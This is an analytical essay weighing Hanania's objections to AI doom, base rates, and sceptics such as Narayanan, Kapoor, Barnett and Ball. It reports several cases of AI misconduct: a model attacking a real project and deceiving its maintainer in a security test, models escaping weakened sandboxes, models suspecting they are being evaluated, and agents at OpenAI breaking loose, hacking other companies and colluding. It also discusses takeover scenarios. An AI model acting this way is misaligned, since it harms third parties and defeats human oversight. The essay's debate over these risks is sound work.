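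A recent incident shows the gap between understanding that an action is harmful and caring about the harm. In July 2026, during a security test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and used deception to put pressure on its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that when the institute's researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, it attacked just as often. When asked about such attacks separately, it often said that they would be harmful. The model had the common sense that Hanania asks for but did not act on it. The test was unusual in that the model had internet access and its safeguards against hacking were off.

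The institute found that newer Claude models attacked less often. In separate tests, Anthropic gave its models a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them, and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 did so in 39 percent of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent. A drop that large within a few months is the best recent evidence for Hanania's optimism, because it suggests developers can correct bad behaviour once they see it.

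It is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use, since a model that behaves well because it suspects a test could produce the same low figures as one that behaves well everywhere. Mythos 5.2 is more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it is being tested, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK institute reports that in 96 percent of cases a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

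A 30 percent probability that alignment is trivial would be hard to defend today. The leading companies have worked on alignment for years and still find serious misconduct in models they had already trained to be safe. But Hanania claimed more than he needed to. Solving alignment in time would avert doom, however hard the work is, and nothing in the recent evidence rules that out.

Hanania gives a 25 percent chance to objection 3, that AI would seek power only if someone programmed it to. He takes it from Pinker, who says that no law of complex systems turns intelligent agents into "ruthless conquistadors" and that women are a highly advanced form of intelligence that evolved without this defect. Pinker is warning against imagining that a machine will inherit the ambitions of aggressive men. Men evolved those ambitions because such ambitions helped some of their ancestors have more children,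 and an AI has no such history.

Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* complained that Pinker had missed instrumental convergence, which Hanania had drawn from the paperclip story. The argument is that power helps with nearly any goal, so a competent machine planner has a reason to seek power even if it does not enjoy dominating anyone and nobody mentioned power during its training. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky's example was a machine that tries to settle a mathematical conjecture and takes over as many computers as it can to help with the search.

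The commenter under Hanania's essay added that "programming in" misdescribes how developers make modern AI. Engineers do not write a model's behaviour line by line. They run an automatic search for a system that scores well on some measure, and they understand little of what the search produces. If systems that pursue goals score better, the search will tend to find them, along with whatever means they use. Other commenters attacked the joke about women. One wrote that a shopper who buys coconut oil bears no grudge against monkeys, but the monkeys still starve when a plantation replaces their forest.

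The shopper also shows where the argument is weakest, because she wants only one tub of oil and will stop when she has it. Instrumental convergence is most threatening for an agent that tries to get as much of something as possible, since no amount of power is ever enough for it. An agent with modest aims has much less reason to take over the world, particularly if trying is risky. No machine seized the world's computers during the wave of mathematical results in 2026, although those systems may have lacked the ability to do so or any reason to think it would help.

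*Instrumental convergence is incoherent* (Arepo, 2026) is the most detailed recent attack on the idea. Arepo, who claims no expertise, argues that people have defined the concept so loosely that it may never have yielded a real prediction. On the most charitable reading, it predicts the behaviour of actual AI systems poorly. Arepo compares it with other sweeping forecasts made before there was anything to test them on, most of which failed. AI-risk writers nevertheless rely heavily on the concept when they forecast an AI takeover.

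Nobody had programmed the model in the UK incident to deceive a stranger, so harmful methods can appear without anyone putting them there, and objection 3 is wrong if taken literally. But one attack during a security test does not show a general drive to gain control. The looser claim that AI systems will mostly stay within the tasks people give them might still deserve a probability of 25 percent or more, depending on whether future systems become more like Minsky's machine or the shopper.

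### Goodwill and trade

Hanania gives objection 4, that AI will be benevolent, only a 10 percent chance of being right. He writes that there may be a law connecting reason with morality, which would explain why people are more moral than other animals and why the smartest people and societies are more ethical than less intelligent ones. A commenter answered that Stalin read literature and was presumably more intelligent than most peasants. This single example is a problem for a law, but it doesn't refute a general tendency.

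AI-risk writers reply with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that high intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The commenter who answered all eight objections asked readers to spend a few minutes planning how to get as many paperclips as possible. Anyone can do this without caring about paperclips, and someone cleverer would produce a better plan. If planning skill is separate from the goal, a mind could exist that uses all its skill to get paperclips and would not want to change its goal, because that would lead to fewer paperclips. Developers know how to select for planning skill, but they have no similar way to ensure moral goals come with it.

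The thesis is that an intelligent machine could have terrible goals, not that it is likely to, so someone who accepts it could still expect AI to pick up decent values from the human writing it learns from. That hope belongs with objection 2, because it relies on training and not on any law of reason. Hanania's evidence is limited in a similar way, because people are social animals who need one another, and if cleverer people do behave better, their intelligence may be helping them act on sympathies they already have. The model in the UK test could often recognise that an attack would be harmful and carried it out anyway, so moral knowledge does not guarantee moral conduct in machines any more than in people. Ten percent is low enough to be a reasonable guess about an old philosophical question.

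In objection 5, also at 10 percent, a superintelligence finds it useful to negotiate with people and keep them around. Hanania credits the argument to Katja Grace, the AI researcher whose survey appears in Alexander's list. In *We Don't Trade With Ants* (2023), she examines the common argument that AI won't trade with humanity because people don't trade with ants. Ants could do plenty of work that people would pay for, such as cleaning inside pipes or driving other insects off crops. People don't trade with them mainly because nobody can explain the deal to them. People can talk to AI systems, so the comparison fails.

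Grace shows that a popular argument against trade is bad, but not that trade would protect anybody. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, as long as each does the work where its advantage is greatest or its disadvantage smallest. But this compares trading only with leaving each other alone, and a superintelligence might instead be able to take the land, energy and materials that people use. Another commenter pointed out that even willing human workers would need wages high enough to live on, and that machines might become cheaper than that.

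The commenter who wrote the long reply also doubted that an AI would keep its promises. People cannot look inside an AI to check whether it will, so it gains nothing by being the kind of agent that does. It might pay people while it needed them and stop once it no longer did.

Pinker's version of the objection is more practical. By Robbins's account, he thinks AI's dependence on chips and electricity that people produce protects against an apocalypse, while Alexander expects people to hand over that power themselves. Pinker is right about the present, when an AI that killed everyone would soon have nobody to run its power stations. But the protection lasts only until machines can do that work, and companies have strong commercial reasons to automate it. A patient AI could cooperate until then. No experiment has tested whether a machine that no longer needed people would still deal fairly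 with them, so this 10 percent is also a guess.

### AIs that check one another

Hanania gives objection 6 another 10 percent. He suggests that several superintelligent AIs might check and balance one another, which could endanger humanity but could also give it opportunities to thrive. He does not explain how this would work.

The long reply in the comments gives two reasons for doubt. First, a sufficiently advanced AI with its own goals would try to stop anyone from building a competitor, because it would have to share resources with it. Second, if several such AIs appeared at about the same time, they could bargain with each other, since each might be able to verify how the others make decisions. Being nearby would not give people a part in the deal, and the AIs might agree to divide up what humanity has. Another commenter thought competition would be fatal. Digital minds can copy themselves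 almost instantly with almost no resources, so any that used resources to look after people would lose ground to those that did not. The commenter who compared AI risk to a hydra had a similar worry, and somebody replied that if most of the AIs were aligned, they could cooperate to prevent such a race.

So far no AI system is far more capable than the others. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's newest model had roughly tied Anthropic's on Epoch's capabilities index, just over a week after Anthropic set the record. That makes a world with several comparable superintelligences easier to imagine than it was in 2023, when many AI-risk writers expected the first one to take over alone. One company could still move ahead quickly if its systems became much better at improving themselves.

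Equal ability does not make AIs protect people from other AIs. Two countries of equal strength may deter each other and still agree to partition a third. Rival AIs would protect humanity only if at least one of them had that goal, or if people could use one to catch another misbehaving. Both would be harder to achieve if every company trained its models in much the same way and gave them the same faults. Hanania's 10 percent is therefore hard to judge without first deciding how well alignment will go.

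## The science-fiction comparison, the burden of proof and other sceptics

The essay's closing comparison with science fiction does not depend on any of the eight objections. Hanania puts the burden of proof on whoever tells the elaborate story, so sceptics could reject AI doom without being able to say where the case for it goes wrong or what will happen instead.

Hanania could mean that AI doom is doubtful because it resembles fiction, or that any detailed account of the future is probably wrong. The essay does not distinguish these arguments, though the first is weak evidence and the second is a serious point.

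### Resemblance to fiction

The comparison is still popular. According to the blogger Alex Wennerberg's *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026), the technology critic Paris Marx calls apocalypse scenarios a "science fictional storyline" that makes AI companies' products look powerful and distracts from their ordinary harms. *The end is nigh*, the Spectator's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, calls part of it "third-rate sci-fi". In September 2026 the news site Zeteo paired a sceptical essay by Marx with Soares's *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (2026), which it introduced as an argument that this is no sci-fi story.

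In *Nathan Robinson's Primary Argument Against AI Risk Is That It Sounds Like Science Fiction*, Bentham's Bulldog, who puts the risk at only a few percent, answers a similar dismissal by the left-wing writer Nathan Robinson. He points out that Robinson would not accept the same dismissal of nuclear war or five degrees of global warming. He argues that any prediction about the future sounds like science fiction, and that GPT-3 would have sounded like it when his parents were children.

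This is a good answer to anyone who relies on resemblance alone. It doesn't show that AI doom is as well supported as the dangers of climate change or nuclear war, because scientists can test climate models against past temperatures, and everyone knows what a nuclear bomb does to a city. Bentham's Bulldog relies instead on surveys of AI researchers and on the argument that nobody knows how to give a superintelligence safe goals. Whether those are convincing doesn't depend on how much they sound like a novel.

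### Detailed stories

Adding detail makes a story more vivid but less likely to be true, because each detail could be wrong. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published a scenario called "Plan D", which wennerberg quotes. In it, an AI releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them silently infect almost everyone, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill the survivors, and robots scan the victims' brains. A story with ten independent details, each with an even chance of being right, has about a one in a thousand chance of being right throughout.

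But the prediction of AI doom doesn't depend on all of Plan D happening. Everyone would still die if the AI used one weapon instead of a dozen, or never scanned a brain. Plan D is one example of how AI could kill everyone, and that outcome can be likely even if each particular way of reaching it is very unlikely. Similarly, someone who plays chess against the best computer program can expect to lose without knowing which moves will beat them.

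Bensinger and colleagues state the general claim without a scenario. They argue that AI can go well beyond human ability, that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, that these would very likely be the wrong goals, and that building one would be lethal. All four claims have to be true, so Hanania can fairly ask for evidence for each. But he is then arguing about the same matters as in his eight objections, which the comparison with science fiction does not let him avoid.

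A future in which everything goes well is also a story. Hanania himself predicts that if AI doesn't destroy humanity, it will be a massive boon. A commenter remarked that the future will be science-fictional either way and people are "just arguing over the subgenre". Hanania could answer that humanity might survive in countless ways, but counting stories doesn't settle the question, just as counting objections or dangers didn't.

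Some detailed stories about AI have also been good forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, wrote the scenario *What 2026 Looks Like* in 2021. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) finds that the scenario's technical predictions held up. Kokotajlo foresaw that text predictors would become chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves, and then agents. He was also right that the largest training run of 2024 would take about 5×10²⁵ arithmetic operations. His predictions about politics, geopolitics and culture mostly failed.

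Hanania's rule would have led people to ignore a useful forecast. But a story about an AI takeover has to get both technology and politics right, because governments and companies would react to what they saw. One successful scenario is also weak evidence about scenarios in general, since people remember the ones that came true.

### Base rates

Putting the burden of proof on the doomers makes sense if such catastrophes are rare. Commenters under Hanania's essay disagreed about which past cases are similar enough to use for a base rate, meaning how often an event has happened in such cases. One pointed out that people have invented many technologies and none has killed everyone or, in recorded history, come close. Others called this survivorship bias, because nobody would be left to count a technology that had killed everyone.

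Survivorship bias weakens the historical record as evidence but does not make it worthless. Humanity could have survived a series of inventions that each killed a tenth of the population, and would then have good reason to fear the next one, but its actual record is much better. Still, no one could observe a past in which humanity had died out, and nuclear weapons, which another commenter mentioned, suggest that some of the good record may be luck.

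A commenter also quoted Scott Alexander's reply to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had stressed that the effects of AI are radically uncertain. Alexander imagines that astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. Nobody would know what was going to happen, but it would be strange to conclude that the ship was therefore safe. There is no base rate for alien starships or for AI above the human level.

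Alexander says that someone could count about a hundred major inventions since agriculture, none of which killed humanity, and put the risk from AI near zero. Someone else could count about a dozen times that a more intelligent human species followed an earlier one, such as *Homo erectus* after *Homo habilis*, and say that the newcomers wiped out their predecessors every time.

Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from a short record, shows how far apart these two reference classes are. If an event has happened s times in n cases, the rule gives a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) that it will happen in the next one. A record of no extinctions in a hundred inventions gives a risk of about 1 percent, and a record of twelve replacements in twelve cases gives 93 percent. Hanania's 12 percent and most of the other estimates in the debate are between them.

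Neither class fits AI well. Most inventions, such as the plough, could never have killed everyone, so their harmlessness is weak evidence about a technology that might. One commenter added that earlier machines mostly did things people are bad at, such as lifting heavy loads, while AI competes with people at the one thing they do far better than any other animal. Some of the older human species may have evolved into the newer ones rather than been wiped out. The older species also did not design their successors or get to test them first.

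Alexander concludes that choosing a base rate requires as much argument as any other approach to the question. That is a problem for Hanania's use of the burden of proof, because his comparison of AI to aliens in fiction also depends on choosing a reference class. He would have to explain why that class is better than inventions or successor species.

### What a 4 percent risk justifies

Hanania thinks a 4 percent chance of preventable doom justifies technical work but not lobbying for government control, because alarm might do harm. He finds it hard to name many voluntarily adopted technologies that did not make the world better off in the long run, so he expects delaying AI, as he thinks happened with nuclear power, to be harmful. During the delay, people could even "just continue being stupid" until a superbug or a nuclear war wiped out civilisation.

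Commenters offered counterexamples, including leaded petrol, asbestos and cigarettes. Leaded petrol is the best of these because it also poisoned people who never bought any, just as a dangerous AI would affect people who had not chosen to use it. One commenter would not board a plane with a 4 percent chance of crashing, and thought this level of risk easily justified billions of dollars for safety research and a regulator able to slow AI development.

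Both sides can accept the 4 percent. They disagree about how much regulation would reduce it and how long the resulting delay would last. Suppose superbugs and nuclear war together have a 0.1 percent chance of ending civilisation each year, and advanced AI would remove that danger. A ten-year delay then adds about 1 percentage point of risk. If researchers could use those ten years to halve the 4 percent, the delay would remove 2 points and be worthwhile on this measure. A hundred-year delay would add nearly 10 points, far more than the 4 it could remove at most.

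Hanania's objection is strong against a permanent ban but much weaker against compulsory testing or a short pause. He could reply that governments rarely give up controls once they have them, and nuclear power is a reasonable example. But governments have strictly regulated aircraft and medicines for decades without putting an end to either.

His own numbers also support political work. He thinks there is a 40 percent chance that politics would block a solution to AI doom even if one existed. Without that obstacle, the preventable risk would be about 7 percent instead of 4. Programmers looking for technical fixes cannot remove the other 3 points of risk, because that requires persuading politicians. Hanania's real complaint must therefore be that he expects the doomers to persuade them of the wrong things.

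### Other sceptical cases

Other sceptics have reached similar conclusions without multiplying probabilities. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect it to transform society over decades. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, criticise Yudkowsky and Soares's book for its lack of evidence. The three founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating labour, and say critics tell them their work will destroy the world. In *2023*, a 2026 essay named after the year he formed his views, the former White House AI adviser Dean Ball argues that a superintelligence would be far from omnipotent.

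| | What they grant about superintelligence | Evidence they look for | Policy they favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | AI will become far more advanced, but the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent | Signs that AI is or is not behaving like earlier technologies | Reducing uncertainty and making society more resilient, without drastic intervention |
| Barnett and colleagues | AI may become powerful enough to resist control, but only by stages | A theory with testable predictions about existing systems | Testing and correcting successive versions |
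| Ball | Machines will probably surpass human intelligence within ten years, but will still need experiments, money and hidden knowledge | A takeover story that respects those limits | No bans or pauses, and no government control over what counts as alignment |

Of the sceptics, Narayanan and Kapoor concede the least. They describe a world in which people and organisations stay in control of advanced AI, and controlling it makes up a growing share of human work. They do not try to predict what comes after that, reasoning that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have prepared for factories but could not have predicted computers. This leaves much of the case for doom unanswered, since AI-risk writers worry most about systems beyond that stage. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to six of their theses, including the idea that people can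 label some risks "speculative" and give them low priority.

Ball grants much more, and says he would support banning AI development if he believed that an AI could master molecular engineering overnight. He doesn't, because he distinguishes intelligence from knowledge. He doubts that a child with an IQ of 1,000, raised by Aristotle, would invent modern science within a few decades. He argues that even a superintelligence could not work out from a map of a dry planet exactly where its rivers would be after fifty years of rain. The scientist Stephen Wolfram calls such processes computationally irreducible, meaning that no calculation can reach the result faster than the process itself. Other knowledge is secret, or spread among the employees of a chipmaker such as TSMC, none of whom has all of it. Ball concludes that a misaligned AI would fail to take over the world even without safeguards.

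A commenter under the essay replied that a takeover does not require anything so difficult. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, AIs take over through fairly normal politics, industrial construction and biological weapons. People already run economies and build the most complicated chipmaking equipment without being able to predict the course of every river. The commenter argued that Ball, to show that AI could not take over, would need to name jobs that people can do and AI will never be able to do.

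A LessWrong reply added that an AI does not have to be omnipotent, only better than people. It also cited Ball's own scenario, in which a future Claude model is part of so much critical infrastructure that people can hardly imagine life without it. Ball offers this as a reason to stay vigilant about alignment, but it also weakens his main argument, because a takeover involves fewer difficult steps if people have already given the AI money, access and authority. The limits on intelligence he describes are better evidence that a takeover would be slow than that it would fail.

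Barnett and colleagues focus more on how anyone could know whether the argument for misalignment is true. One of the three parts of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is a story about a fictional AI called Sable. The chapter with their main argument for misalignment contains a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company, but almost no research on real systems. Barnett and colleagues want a theory that also predicts something about today's AI, and they consider one that makes predictions only about future superintelligence unfalsifiable in practice. They don't demand evidence from a superintelligence that does not exist yet.

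Yudkowsky and Soares do list real misconduct in an online appendix, such as models that resorted to blackmail or regularly cheated on coding tasks. They take it as a sign of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this behaviour is typically human. That may be true, but a theory of human drives that explains blackmail as easily as kindness is hard to falsify too. Human drives in an AI would also not be very reassuring. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that even a human who became superintelligent could cause a disaster, because other people would not share all of that person's goals.

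Another commenter there defended arguments from logic, on the grounds that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems, and that sceptics call the experiment artificial if researchers provoke it in weaker ones. This is a fair complaint, but someone who says that a well-behaved model proves nothing, because it is too weak or only pretending, needs a good reason to count a badly behaved one as evidence.

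Narayanan and Kapoor give no probabilities, but they do make testable predictions. *ai is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, says that events have already falsified some of their predictions about forecasting and persuasion, or soon will. Its author also thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong in doubting that the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. Readers can check claims like these within a few years, unlike Hanania's 88 percent.

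### Correcting mistakes in time

All three critiques rely on people correcting problems as they appear. Ball expects people to "muddle through" alignment without ever solving it. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence, which they think would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says there is work to do to prepare for catastrophic risks "but we're on track".

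Yudkowsky and Soares think this approach will fail because engineers can test their methods only on an AI too weak to kill everyone, but the methods must work the first time on one that is strong enough. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect a sudden jump from one to the other. They compare future AI to Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which can't conquer the world either. They argue that AI systems will pass through a long period of partial power, during which developers can find and fix faults, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

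A gradual increase in AI's power helps only if people can see its faults along the way. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI to captive dragons that behave well until they are big enough to burn their owners. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would make them safer. But the comparison is reasonable in one respect, because an agent with bad intentions may wait until it can act on them.

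The events of 2026 tested both positions. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, written for the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) say that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, soon reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. Groups of agents worked together to cheat on tasks, acquire resources and investigate their own mortality. OpenAI did not begin to explain what had happened until the end of July, and in August the situation turned out to be much worse than the company had first implied.

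Barnett and colleagues had written in November 2025 that people rarely, if ever, catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone. Cheating and hacking are far less serious than such a plot, and agents that "debated, pressured one another, anointed leaders" fit a theory of human drives at least as well as one of alien drives. But AI-risk writers had predicted for years that capable agents would acquire resources as a means to other goals. The agents' behaviour is the kind of evidence from existing systems that Barnett and colleagues said was missing, and it supports instrumental convergence more strongly than the single attack in the UK security test does.

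The same events give some support to the idea of correcting AI in stages. Yudkowsky and colleagues cite the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of several secret AI "civilizations", each wiped out before another started, so the agents could still be stopped. But the problem recurred several times within one summer, so whatever OpenAI learned from the early cases did not prevent the later ones. Developers would have to learn faster than that to be ready for a system they could not shut down.
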